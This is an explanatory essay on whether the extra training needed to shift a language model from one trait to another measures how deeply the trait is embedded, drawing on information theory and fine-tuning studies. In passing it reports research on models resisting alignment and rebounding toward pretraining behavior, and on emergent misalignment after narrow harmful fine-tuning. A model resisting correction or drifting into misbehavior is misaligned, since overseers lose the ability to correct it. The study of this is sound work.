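# Asymmetric learnability as a measure of how deeply a trait is embedded in a model

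## What is being compared, and what could "deeply embedded" mean?

Asymmetric learnability means that a language model needs more training to switch from one behavior to another than to switch back. For example, a developer might need 400 example answers to make a terse model long-winded, but only 100 to make a long-winded model terse. One possible interpretation is that terseness is more deeply embedded than long-windedness, because removing it takes four times as many examples as instilling it.

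If the inference is sound, a developer could rank a model's traits by depth using only a set of training runs, and could find out whether, for example, the model's honesty would survive the next round of fine-tuning. Whether the inference is sound depends partly on what "deeply embedded" means, and people use the phrase for several properties that don't necessarily occur together.

Literature searches found no work that proposes this measure under its own name, so the idea has to be pieced together from theories that treat learning as data compression, tests of what a network learns from few examples, work that uses speed of adaptation to tell cause from effect, studies of how easily safety training can be undone, and attempts to remove knowledge from models.

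A trait here is a model's stable tendency to behave one way rather than another across many prompts. For example, a habit of giving short answers is a trait, while one short answer is a behavior. *Value Drifts* (2025) similarly distinguishes a model's value, the latent position behind its responses, from its stance, the position it takes on one particular prompt. Training examples are all individual behaviors, but the claim about depth concerns traits.

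### How training changes a model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on a much smaller set of prompts paired with the answers the developers want. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before DPO.

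A pretrained model can answer in many styles. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching the model to simulate diverse characters, and later training as drawing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. On this view, terse and long-winded characters are both available before any fine-tuning, though in unequal proportions.

Pretraining and SFT both minimize cross-entropy loss. For a prompt x and a target answer y, the loss is −log p(y | x), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target, usually averaged over tokens. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.5 costs 0.69, and a token at 0.01 costs 4.6. A gradient step is one small adjustment of the weights that lowers the loss on a batch of examples:

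θ_new = θ_old − η∇L

Here θ stands for the weights, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far to move along that slope.

Many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. LoRA replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + UV, where U and V are thin matrices that together contain far fewer numbers than W. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can take. A rank-1 adapter can shift a layer's output along only one direction.

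Percentages are a poor scale for the strength of a trait because they bunch up near 0 and 100. Log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one behavior divided by that of the other, spread out the ends. A model that gives terse answers half the time has log-odds of 0 for terseness, compared with about 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports an extreme case. A model with ordinary fine-tuning mentioned Trump in about 0.06% of its completions, and a model fine-tuned to pick up a preference for Trump did so in about 78%, a gap of about 8.6 in log-odds. A behavior that began at 78% would have to reach roughly 99.995% to show an equal gain, so the starting point matters a lot even on this scale.

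### Three ways to run the comparison

In a common-start design, the experimenter trains two copies of one model, one toward A and the other toward B. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues, 2026) used this design with political opinions. For each of 18 Swiss election candidates, the researchers trained a separate copy of the same base model on the candidate's answers to 48 survey questions and tested it on 12 more. Copies trained on left-wing candidates predicted the held-out answers better than copies trained on centrist or right-wing ones.

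That could mean the base model leaned left, or that left-wing candidates are easier to predict. To tell which, the team reversed every answer and trained again. Scores for the right-wing candidates rose, and scores for the left-wing ones fell to about the right's original level, which is what a lean in the base model would produce. But the reversed right-wing profiles still did not reach the left's original score, so Berdoz and colleagues suggest that left-leaning profiles may be inherently easier to model. They compared results from a fixed amount of data, whereas the terse and long-winded example compares how much data it takes to reach a fixed result. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports the same unevenness across fifteen values trained into models. Values with similar amounts of training data did not show up equally in the models' answers.

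Starting both training runs from the same base model has a weakness. If that model is already terse 90% of the time and the target is 90%, the run toward terseness needs no examples, and the asymmetry only reflects how terse the model was at the start.

A crossed design removes the head start. The experimenter first trains one model to be terse and another to be long-winded, then trains each toward the other's behavior. The 400 and the 100 come from a comparison like this. In the first stage, both models can receive the same amount of training (a matched dose), or each can train until both show their own behavior equally strongly (a matched criterion). If terseness is quicker to learn, a matched dose leaves the terse model with a stronger trait than its counterpart, so it has to change more in the second stage.

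The closest existing use of the measure is the crossed design in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Ji, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on a dataset split into three equal parts, saved a copy after each part, and had the copies answer a fresh set of prompts. They then trained the earlier copy on the later copy's answers, which they call forward alignment, and the later copy on the earlier copy's answers, which they call inverse alignment. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a general instruction dataset, the training loss for the first two copies was 0.2018 for forward alignment and 0.1589 for inverse alignment. The inverse loss was lower in all 27 of their comparisons, though in one the losses were 0.1721 forward and 0.1719 inverse. The later copy has had more training by design, and the two losses are measured on different texts.

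The two legs of a crossed design may not be opposite directions of the same change. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of a model, each toward a different trait, and recorded how each copy's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) had shifted. All the copies shared a large drift caused by fine-tuning itself. After the analysis removed that drift, the shifts for behaviorally opposite traits pointed no more in opposite directions than those for random pairs did (p = 0.68). Learning to be long-winded may therefore differ from unlearning terseness, and if one leg takes more training than the other, that doesn't necessarily mean the model leans toward one end of a single scale.

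The third design trains a trait out of a model, then trains it back in, and measures how much training the return takes. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) did this in both orders on one 14-billion-parameter model, using 6,000 financial questions that each had a risky and a safe answer. Training on the risky answers produced emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behavior after training on narrow harmful data. Forty safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and it did not return even when the model was trained on the risky answers again. This does not show that good behavior is embedded far more deeply than bad, because the safe answers were also much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again.

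These experiments do not all measure the same thing, and the choice of measure can change the answer. Counting examples treats a 20-word answer and a 400-word answer as equal, although the long one supplies twenty times as many words to learn from. The number of gradient steps depends on the batch size and learning rate. Final loss, which Ji and colleagues use, records how well the model fits the new data when training stops, regardless of how long training took. Another measure is the straight-line distance between the weights before and after training. Changes in weights and changes in behavior do not always match, though. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) edited models' weights to make them refuse less or answer more briefly, then fine-tuned them and checked separately whether the behavior and the edit had survived. Behavior could recover without the edit being reversed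 at all.

### Four meanings of depth

One meaning of "deeply embedded" is that the model is already very likely to show the behavior before the training under study. This prior strength can be expressed directly in log-odds and estimated by sampling a few thousand answers, without a training run.

A trait is resistant if it takes a lot of pressure to displace, and a common behavior may or may not be resistant. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on neutral data and tracked how often they named various animals as favorites. The probabilities that started highest fluctuated the most, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. Some of this is probably arithmetic, because a probability near zero has little room to fluctuate. The result still gives some reason to doubt that a model's most frequent behaviors are the hardest to displace.

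Speed of learning can't be inferred from the starting point either. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compared pairs of model copies in which only one had earlier had control over its rewards. On two of the four target sequences, the copies with that history began 2.36 and 0.88 percentage points behind their twins. After four updates, they led by 9.66 and 12.21 points. After sixteen, both groups had reached the same level, close to the maximum. Which group appears ahead, if either, therefore depends on how many updates the experimenter runs before measuring.

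Experiments with prompts also have trouble separating resistance from the starting point. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) added statements of principle to the instructions of six models to push them toward or away from 32 traits. They name two effects that a sound measure has to separate: a baseline that is already off-center, and resistance to moving even where there is room. A single statement moved one Llama 3 model an average of 0.22 of the scale toward a trait and 0.56 away from it. But their index divides the movement by the full length of the scale, so a model that starts near the top can score only a little in the upward direction, however easily it moves. Lack of room could therefore explain much of the gap between 0.22 and 0.56.

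*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) makes this objection about political prompts. Its seven models moved 51.97 points toward right-wing economic positions and 37.76 points toward left-wing ones, but six of them had started on the left and so had further to move right. Results were less uniform on a measure of how close the models came to the requested position.

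The third meaning is that a trait returns after it seems to have been removed, as people often mean when they say a habit "runs deep." Ji and colleagues define this separately from resistance and call it rebound, in which a fine-tuned model that trains briefly in the opposite direction quickly moves back toward its pretraining behavior. A trait can also remain inside a model that seldom shows it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed a trait down ten generations of models. By the tenth, the share of answers that showed the trait had fallen to 21% of the first teacher's level, while a probe that reads the trait from a model's activations still registered 47% to 58%. Counting visible behavior cannot show whether this remnant makes the trait easier to revive.

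The last meaning is breadth, or how many situations the trait shows up in. A model that is terse about cooking, code and grief has a broader trait than one that is terse only about arithmetic. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) studies breadth by training a persona into a model in one domain and measuring how often it appears in others. The paper also uses the word "depth", but for the position of the trained layers in the network, which is unrelated to how firmly a trait is held. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine breadth and resistance in one term in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, where they define rigidity as a tendency toward stances that "persist across prompts and resist surface-level correction".

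An invented case shows how far the four can come apart. Two models, X and Y, both tend to be terse.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Terse answers to everyday questions, before training | 95% | 70% |
| Long-winded examples needed to bring that down to 10% | 60 | 600 |
| Terse answers after later training on unrelated text | 65% | 12% |
| Kinds of prompt, out of ten, that mostly got terse answers at the start | 3 | 9 |
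| Terse examples needed to get from 10% back to 70% | 15 | 600 |

Terseness is deeper in X by prior strength and return, and deeper in Y by resistance and breadth. In X the ratio of the two example counts is 60 to 15, or four to one, as in the opening example. By the inference drawn there, terseness is deeply embedded in X, although 60 examples are enough to remove it. In Y the ratio is one to one, so by the same inference terseness has no depth at all, although removing it takes 600 examples, ten times as many as in X. Dividing one count by the other cancels whatever makes a model slow to change in both directions. A developer worried about tampering would care more about how many examples it takes to remove the trait.

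## In theory, when does the difference between the two directions reveal the prior?

Of the four meanings of depth, prior strength has the best theoretical support. For an ideal learner with unlimited computing time, a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin shows that the extra information needed to learn in one direction equals the difference in prior strength, up to a small error. But gradient descent is not an ideal learner. In a simpler model, where a learner adds up evidence example by example, the prior can drop out of the comparison completely, depending on how the experimenter sets up the two runs.

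### The ideal learner

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. According to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, switching to another programming language changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

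Let A and B be complete specifications of two behaviors, such as a program that answers any prompt tersely and one that answers at length. Kolmogorov and Levin proved that describing the pair costs the same in either order:

K(A, B) = K(A) + K(B | A) = K(B) + K(A | B)

This is called symmetry of information. The equalities hold up to an error that grows only logarithmically. Rearranging them gives

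K(B | A) − K(A | B) = K(B) − K(A)

The left side is how much harder it is to go from A to B than from B to A, and the right side is how much more complex B is than A.

A fine-tuning experiment starts from a pretrained model, M, so every program should receive M as free input too. The same steps then give, again up to a logarithmic error,

K(B | A, M) − K(A | B, M) = K(B | M) − K(A | M)

Suppose that, given M, terseness takes 150 bits to specify and long-windedness takes 450, and that the two specifications have 50 bits in common. Switching from terse to long-winded then takes 400 bits, and switching back takes 100. The difference is 300 bits, the same as between the two specifications. If they had 100 bits in common, the switches would take 350 and 50 bits. The difference would still be 300, but the ratio would rise from 4 to 7. In the ideal case, then, an experimenter should use the difference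 between the two directions rather than the ratio.

The right side is also a log-odds. The universal prior probability of x is the probability that a computer prints x when it runs a program written by coin flips. Levin's Coding Theorem, which *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) summarizes, equates K(x) with the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, up to a constant. A behavior whose description is 300 bits shorter than another's therefore has prior odds of roughly 2³⁰⁰ to 1 in its favor.

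This prior differs somewhat from the one an experimenter gets by sampling M's answers. A program can briefly describe a behavior that M often shows by using M's own probabilities. But a behavior that M rarely shows may also have a short description. For example, a model that never talks like a pirate unprompted may do it perfectly after a one-line instruction.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) make "K given M" measurable in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define the complexity of a task, given a model's weights, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score using those weights. To find short programs, they compressed prompts, training examples or LoRA adapters and counted the bits. On their own, the pretrained models got between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of grade-school math problems right. A program of 4,358 bits,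 about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. Correct solutions therefore looked rare in the pretrained models' samples, even though a short program was enough to elicit them.

Further training can bring them closer still. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best math score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. The post-training data included the training set for these math problems, which may explain part of the drop in program length.

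No algorithm can compute these complexities, so every measured length is only an upper limit on the true one. This is a serious problem for a measure built on a difference, because subtracting one upper limit from another gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true difference. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same weakness in one of their methods. It uses the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss to estimate how much information the model has absorbed, which amounts to subtracting one code length from another.

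The logarithmic error can matter too. *Symmetry of Information* (Zimand, 2012) gives an example. In it, a random string is about a million bits long, its length is itself a random-looking number, and a second string of 20 bits records that length. Anyone who has the long string can count its bits and recover the short one, but the short string doesn't help in writing the long one if the length was already known. The long string therefore gives about 20 bits more information about the short one than the short one gives about the long one. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits each come to about 112 billion bits, and the logarithm of that is about 37. An error of a few times 37 bits would hide a preference of 16 to 1, which is worth 4 bits, but not a difference of several thousand bits.

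K(A | M) is the complexity of A minus whatever M already contains about A, so even an exact measurement would mix the two. Terseness could have a short description because M has learned a lot about terseness, or because terseness is simple for any learner. Only the first explanation sounds like something embedded in M. Separating them requires knowing the complexity of the behavior without M. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information a model contains about a task as the difference between the task's complexity without the model and its complexity given the model. They could not measure this difference directly, because that would require finding the shortest program that solves the task without a pretrained model.

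### Distances between learning tasks

Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, build a distance between classification tasks from the same ingredients. A task, for them, is a finite dataset D of inputs with labels. A good model p of the dataset is one that minimizes

L(p) + βK(p)

where L(p) is the total cross-entropy loss on the dataset, K(p) is the complexity of the model, and β sets the price of complexity. Several models may reach the minimum, and the definition keeps the simplest of them. The distance from task 1 to task 2 is then

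d(1 → 2) = max over p₁ of [ min over p₂ of K(p₂ | p₁) ]

Here p₁ ranges over the simplest good models of task 1 and p₂ over those of task 2. The formula gives the number of bits needed to get from the worst-case starting model to the nearest good model of the new task.

If each task has only one such model, the two directions differ by K(p₂ | p₁) − K(p₁ | p₂), which equals K(p₂) − K(p₁) by symmetry of information. The distance therefore gives the same answer as the derivation above.

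Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018), in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, use a version that is easier to compute. They write C(D) for the lowest achievable sum of loss and complexity on a dataset, and define

d(1 → 2) = C(D₁ ∪ D₂) − C(D₁)

Swapping the tasks leaves the combined dataset unchanged. The two directions therefore differ by exactly C(D₂) − C(D₁), with no logarithmic error.

They compared this distance with real training times on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and several related datasets. They trained a network on one task, fine-tuned it on another, and recorded how long the loss took to fall below a threshold. Moving from a complex task to a related simpler one, such as from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, was generally easier than the reverse. Moving from MNIST to CIFAR-100 was among the hard cases. Across several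 pairs of tasks, fine-tuning time increased with the computed distance.

In these results, networks are slow to leave digit reading and quick to return to it because digits are easier to learn than photographs. This fits the theory, in which a simple task has a high prior by definition. But it is a problem for a developer who wants to know what one particular model has absorbed, because the asymmetry makes digit reading look more deeply embedded than photograph recognition even though no earlier training had given these networks a preference for digits.

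Tasks like these also differ from opposed traits because a network can learn digits and photographs together but cannot answer the same prompt both tersely and at length. Achille and colleagues avoid such conflicts by tagging every input with its source dataset, so the input to a joint model always identifies the task. A crossed experiment on traits normally has no tag, and the new behavior replaces the old one.

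### Why gradient descent may not pay the ideal cost

Two models can be close in description length even if gradient descent is unlikely to get from one to the other. Achille and colleagues (2018) split the probability that training moves from one set of weights to another in a given time into two factors. The first depends only on how much the loss, including a penalty on large weights, falls from the first set to the second. The other factor, reachability, depends on all the paths between them and is small if every path is improbable.

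Reachability can matter a lot even when two tasks are intuitively almost identical. Achille and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a network that began training on slightly blurred images could not be fine-tuned to solve the same task on sharp ones. They interpret this to mean that the early training had led the network toward a solution far from any of the best solutions for sharp images, and that small downhill steps could not get it out.

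For this reason they treat their distance only as a lower bound on the difficulty of fine-tuning. Lower bounds on the two directions don't determine the difference between them. Ideal values of 400 and 100 bits could both become 450 once detours are included, which would remove the asymmetry. Two equal ideal values could also become unequal.

Training time is not proportional to bits either. In the 2018 analysis, the expected time to reach a solution grows as

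e^(ΔC/D)

where ΔC is the difference in complexity to overcome and D is the amount of noise in training, which depends on the learning rate and batch size. Doubling ΔC squares this factor. A modest difference in bits could therefore show up as an enormous ratio of training steps, and a change of batch size alone could alter the ratio.

Limited computing time causes a more basic problem, because symmetry of information itself can fail. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. A function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse is called a one-way function. Finzi and colleagues consider a one-way function that shuffles the set of all strings of a given length. The input X and the output Y are then equally random, so neither has a higher prior, and a learner with unlimited computing time can work out either from the other. A learner with realistic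 time limits can predict Y from X but not X from Y. They prove that if such functions exist, the total description length for this learner depends on whether X or Y is described first. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) reports similar earlier results.

Finzi and colleagues also observed such gaps in trained transformers. One experiment used a row of binary cells that a fixed rule updates step by step, a process that researchers believe to be one-way. Models that predicted the later row from the earlier one reached the lowest possible loss, while models that predicted in reverse stayed above it. Another experiment trained models on chess games written with the final board either after the moves or before them. The board-first games were harder to predict with more compute, but the gap vanished with little compute.

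These experiments show that the two directions can differ even when the priors are equal, and that the size of the difference can depend on how much compute the learner has. But none of them retrained a model from one trait to another, and terse and long-winded answers are not related the way primes are to their product.

### A toy model with evidence in bits

A much cruder model of learning, with invented numbers, makes the effect of the experimental design easier to see. It doesn't describe any real network. A learner keeps a running total, the log-odds of A over B, in bits. Each training example for A raises the total by a fixed amount, and each example for B lowers it.

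The total starts at +4, which means odds of 16 to 1 for A, or a probability of 94%. Each example shifts the total by 0.5 bits. The learner counts as having acquired A when the total reaches +6 (98.5% for A), and B when it reaches −6.

| Design | Examples to reach B | Examples to reach A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common start | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Crossed, matched criterion | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Crossed, matched dose of 30 | 50 | 34 | 16 |
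| Crossed, matched criterion, no prior, A examples worth 1 bit | 24 | 12 | 12 |

When both runs start from the same point, the difference between them clearly reveals the prior, which gives the run toward A a head start. The run toward B has to cover 10 bits, from +4 to −6, which takes 20 examples. The run toward A has to cover only 2 bits, which takes 4 examples.

With a matched criterion, the experimenter first trains one copy up to +6 bits and another down to −6. Training each copy to the other's level then covers 12 bits, so each needs 24 examples. The difference between the two directions is zero, so it doesn't reveal the prior, even though the original model favored A by 16 to 1.

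If both copies are first trained on the same number of examples, the difference between the numbers of examples needed to reverse them again reveals the prior. After 30 examples, which are worth 15 bits, the copy trained toward A is at +19 and the copy trained toward B is at −11. Getting from +19 to −6 takes 50 examples, and getting from −11 to +6 takes 34. The difference is again 16, which is twice the prior divided by the bits per example. After a first stage of 300 examples, the difference would still be 16, but the counts would be 320 and 304, and their ratio of 1.05 would be easy to miss.

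In the last row of the table there is no prior, so the total starts at 0, but each example of A is now worth 1 bit and each example of B still 0.5. This could happen if A's data is clearer or easier to learn from. Under the matched criterion, it takes 24 examples to get from A to B and 12 to get back, which could be mistaken for evidence that A is deeper. With a matched dose of 30, the gap grows to 72 examples against 21, because the copy trained on A then has further to come back. So the matched criterion removes the effect of the prior but not the effect of the difference in the data, and a matched dose removes neither.

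An experimenter who ran both the common-start design and the matched-criterion design could separate the prior from the effect of each example. In the original setup, reaching B takes 20 examples from the common start and 24 from the A copy. Dividing 20 by 24 cancels the effect of each B example and shows that the original model had to travel five-sixths of the distance from +6 to −6, so it started at +4. In the toy model, though, this only recovers the starting log-odds, which the experimenter could have estimated by sampling, without any training.

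Some results suggest that language models combine a prior with evidence in roughly this way when they learn from a prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers in the style of a persona, such as a psychopath. They modeled the log-odds of the persona as a prior plus evidence from the examples. They also steered the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, which they treated as a change in the prior. On held-out data, their predictions correlated at 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities. Steering toward the persona reduced the number of examples Llama needed to adopt it, as a stronger prior should.

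*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar model for a task in which a language model must work out which hidden structure generated a text. It gives more complex hypotheses lower prior log-odds, which brings the toy model's prior close to the description lengths of the ideal theory.

In both papers, however, evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues make it proportional to N^(1−α) after N examples, with α between 0 and 1. If α were 0.5, covering 10 bits would take 25 times as many examples as covering 2 bits, not 5 times as many. Anyone who counted examples and assumed that each added the same amount of evidence would therefore greatly overestimate the strength of the prior.

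Prompting also leaves the weights unchanged, so these results don't show that fine-tuning follows the same rule. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) links fine-tuning to Bayesian inference. If the training answers are samples from an ideal Bayesian learner's predictions, supervised fine-tuning brings the model as close to those predictions as it can get. A crossed experiment doesn't meet this condition, because every answer in the second stage shows the new behavior. The loss therefore keeps pushing the model toward certainty, and the prior affects only where training starts and how long it takes.

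### What a trained model keeps of its starting point

Under the matched criterion, the prior still makes one direction harder in the ideal theory, but in the toy model the count is 24 in both directions. The results differ because M, the original model, plays a different role in each. The ideal formula supplies M as a free input in both directions, so a learner that has fully taken on A can still use whatever M made easy. In the toy model, M is only a head start of 4 bits, and once the two copies reach +6 and −6, neither has any record of where it started.

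In the first stage, bringing one copy to +6 took 4 examples, while bringing the other to −6 took 20. An experimenter who reports only the second stage omits this difference.

Some training methods do keep M available. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the objective rewards good answers and penalizes moving away from a frozen reference model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that the best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by an exponential factor that depends on the reward, so on the log-odds scale the reward adds to the prior.

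With the toy numbers and M as the reference, holding the model at +6 requires a reward advantage of 2 bits for A, and holding it at −6 requires one of 10 bits for B. These figures don't depend on what the model learned in between, so here the prior still affects the result even under a matched criterion. If the experimenter instead freezes a new reference copy after the first stage, each direction requires an advantage of 12 bits, and the prior cancels again. DPO involves the same choice of reference.

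Supervised fine-tuning ordinarily has no such anchor, and how much of M it preserves has to be measured. The studies listed in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) disagree about catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning on one task badly damages a model's performance on others. One reports a drop of about 10% on a broad test of knowledge after a series of fine-tuning runs. Another concludes that fine-tuning mostly skews the model's inference about which task it is facing, without erasing its earlier abilities. If that is right, much of M remains in the A copy and the B copy, and the toy model's assumption that they have no memory of it is wrong.

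The training settings probably matter too. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that low learning rates in fine-tuning tend to preserve the base model's features and capabilities. If two teams ran the same crossed experiment with the same data and matched criterion, the prior might therefore show up only for the team that used a lower learning rate in the first stage.

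## How has the amount of data needed been used to measure a model's biases?

Several research groups have measured a network's biases by how much data it needs, although they compared rules for labeling inputs rather than traits. Any finite training set fits more than one rule. If every sentence labeled "yes" contains the word "the" and also has a main verb ending in "-ing", a network could learn to label sentences by either feature. Researchers call its tendency to learn one rule over another an inductive bias. To measure this bias, an experimenter can add examples that fit only one of the rules. The more of these examples the network needs before it learns that rule, the stronger its bias toward the other.

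### Tipping a model toward one rule

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used this method on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers usually fine-tune to classify text. They created 20 tasks by pairing each of four linguistic features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with each of five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains "the". The two features always agreed in the training sentences, so a rule based on either one gave the right labels, but they always conflicted in the test sentences. A model scored −1 if it consistently followed the surface rule and 1 if it consistently followed the linguistic rule.

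A model might ignore a feature because it can't detect it. To rule this out, Warstadt and colleagues first fine-tuned every model on each feature separately and excluded the features it failed to learn. Then, in a step they call inoculation, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the ambiguous training examples (10, 30 or 100 in a training set of 10,000) with examples that only the linguistic rule labeled correctly.

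They compared 13 models. They pretrained 12 of them, three on each of four amounts of text, and the other was the public version of RoBERTa.

| Words of pretraining text | Inoculating examples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 100, if ever |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | between 10 and 30 |
| about 30 billion (public RoBERTa) | around 0 |

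Most of the models, including those with little pretraining, could detect both kinds of feature. Further pretraining mainly changed which features they relied on. A model's ability to perform a behavior is therefore weak evidence of how readily it will adopt that behavior as its rule.

Every model in this experiment received the same inoculating examples, so differences in the number needed must come from the models. Asymmetric learnability lacks this safeguard. Training one model toward terseness and another toward long-windedness requires different examples, so a difference in the number needed could come from the examples.

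The results in the table combine all 20 tasks, but the individual pairs varied a lot. Most of the models followed a linguistic rule over sentence length even without inoculation, but they strongly favored title case over a linguistic rule. The strength of a linguistic rule therefore depended on the feature it was paired with. The same may be true of traits. For example, terseness could be hard to replace with long-windedness but easy to replace with answers in bullet points.

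A model can also abandon one rule without adopting its rival. On one pair of features, the models with the least pretraining eventually stopped following the surface rule but never adopted the linguistic one. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, studied this problem with small networks that labeled sequences of ten numbers. The correct label depended on a feature that was often hard to detect, such as whether two neighboring numbers matched. In the original training data, the number 2 appeared whenever this feature did, so the networks could use it as an easy shortcut.

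Jha and colleagues then added examples that had the harder feature but no 2. Adding up to about 2,000 of these, or 1% of the training data, lowered accuracy on some kinds of test sequence. The pattern of errors suggested that the networks were still relying on the 2 and had only changed their answer for sequences without one. Accuracy improved on all kinds of test sequence only with more examples. In an experiment on traits, a terse model might similarly stop being terse after 50 examples but need 500 to give competent long answers. Whether the experimenter finds an asymmetry could depend on which of these counts as the switch.

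### Measuring the preference in bits

Inoculation gives only a rough measure, such as "between 30 and 100 examples". Description length is more precise. It treats learning as a way for a sender to transmit labels to a receiver in as few bits as possible. Both have the inputs, the training procedure and identical copies of a network, but only the sender has the labels.

1. The sender transmits a first block of labels at a fixed cost.
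2. Both parties train their networks on that block, so the copies remain identical.
3. The sender encodes the next block using the network's predictions. A label to which the network gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. Both parties retrain on all the labels sent so far, and the sender encodes another block.
5. When all the labels have been sent, the costs of the blocks add up to the description length.

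Apart from the fixed cost of the first block, the total is

L = − Σ_t Σ_(i in block t+1) log₂ p_t(y_i | x_i)

where p_t is the network after training on the first t blocks. A network that quickly learns the pattern pays little for the later blocks.

Suppose a network has trained on the ambiguous sentences from the opening example. The experimenter takes 16 sentences on which the two rules disagree and sends their labels in four blocks of four. Two runs start from this network, one with labels that follow the "the" rule and one with labels that follow the "-ing" rule. The probabilities here are invented.

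| Block | Probability of each correct label, "the" rule | Cost in bits | Probability of each correct label, "-ing" rule | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 1.2 | | 16.8 |

By the fourth block the network predicts both sets of labels equally well, so comparing final accuracy would show no preference. But the description lengths differ by 15.6 bits. Of these, 11.2 come from the first block, before the network has seen any sentence that separates the rules, when its log-odds favor the "the" rule by 2.8 bits for each of four labels. The other 4.4 bits come from the later blocks, while the network is still learning the "-ing" rule. Description length therefore reflects both the strength of the network's prior and its speed of learning.

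Block size affects the mixture. If the sender transmitted all 16 labels at once, the code lengths would be 3.1 and 48 bits, and the speed of learning would not affect them. Smaller blocks give the network more chances to learn along the way. A fair comparison has to use the same blocks for both rules.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, used this method to compare rules in sequence-to-sequence learners, networks that turn one string of symbols into another. They trained several kinds of network from scratch, sometimes on a single example. In one task, the example paired a string of 40 a's with a string of 40 b's. A network could learn to count, producing one b for every a, or to memorize, producing 40 b's whatever the input.

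For an LSTM without attention, the description length was 0.01 nats for labels that followed from counting and 97.51 for labels that followed from memorizing, which indicates a preference for counting. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) Transformers had the opposite preference. When the example had only 10 symbols, none of the LSTM's 100 training runs followed either rule perfectly, so the measure based on accuracy showed no preference. Description length showed a preference for memorizing, at 48.67 nats compared with 88.27 for counting. Changing only the length of the example had reversed the LSTM's preference, so the inductive bias, at least in this case, depended on the training data as well as the network.

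In another task, networks were trained on examples in which the word "thrice" before a symbol meant repeating the output three times. With 6 such examples, a convolutional network had a shorter description length for a rule that ignored "thrice" before new symbols (29.66 nats) than for one that applied it to them (131.63 nats). With 36 examples, it favored the rule that applied "thrice" (1.44 nats against 49.92). As in inoculation, it took a certain amount of evidence to overturn a preference, but description length also measured how large the preference was before and after it reversed.

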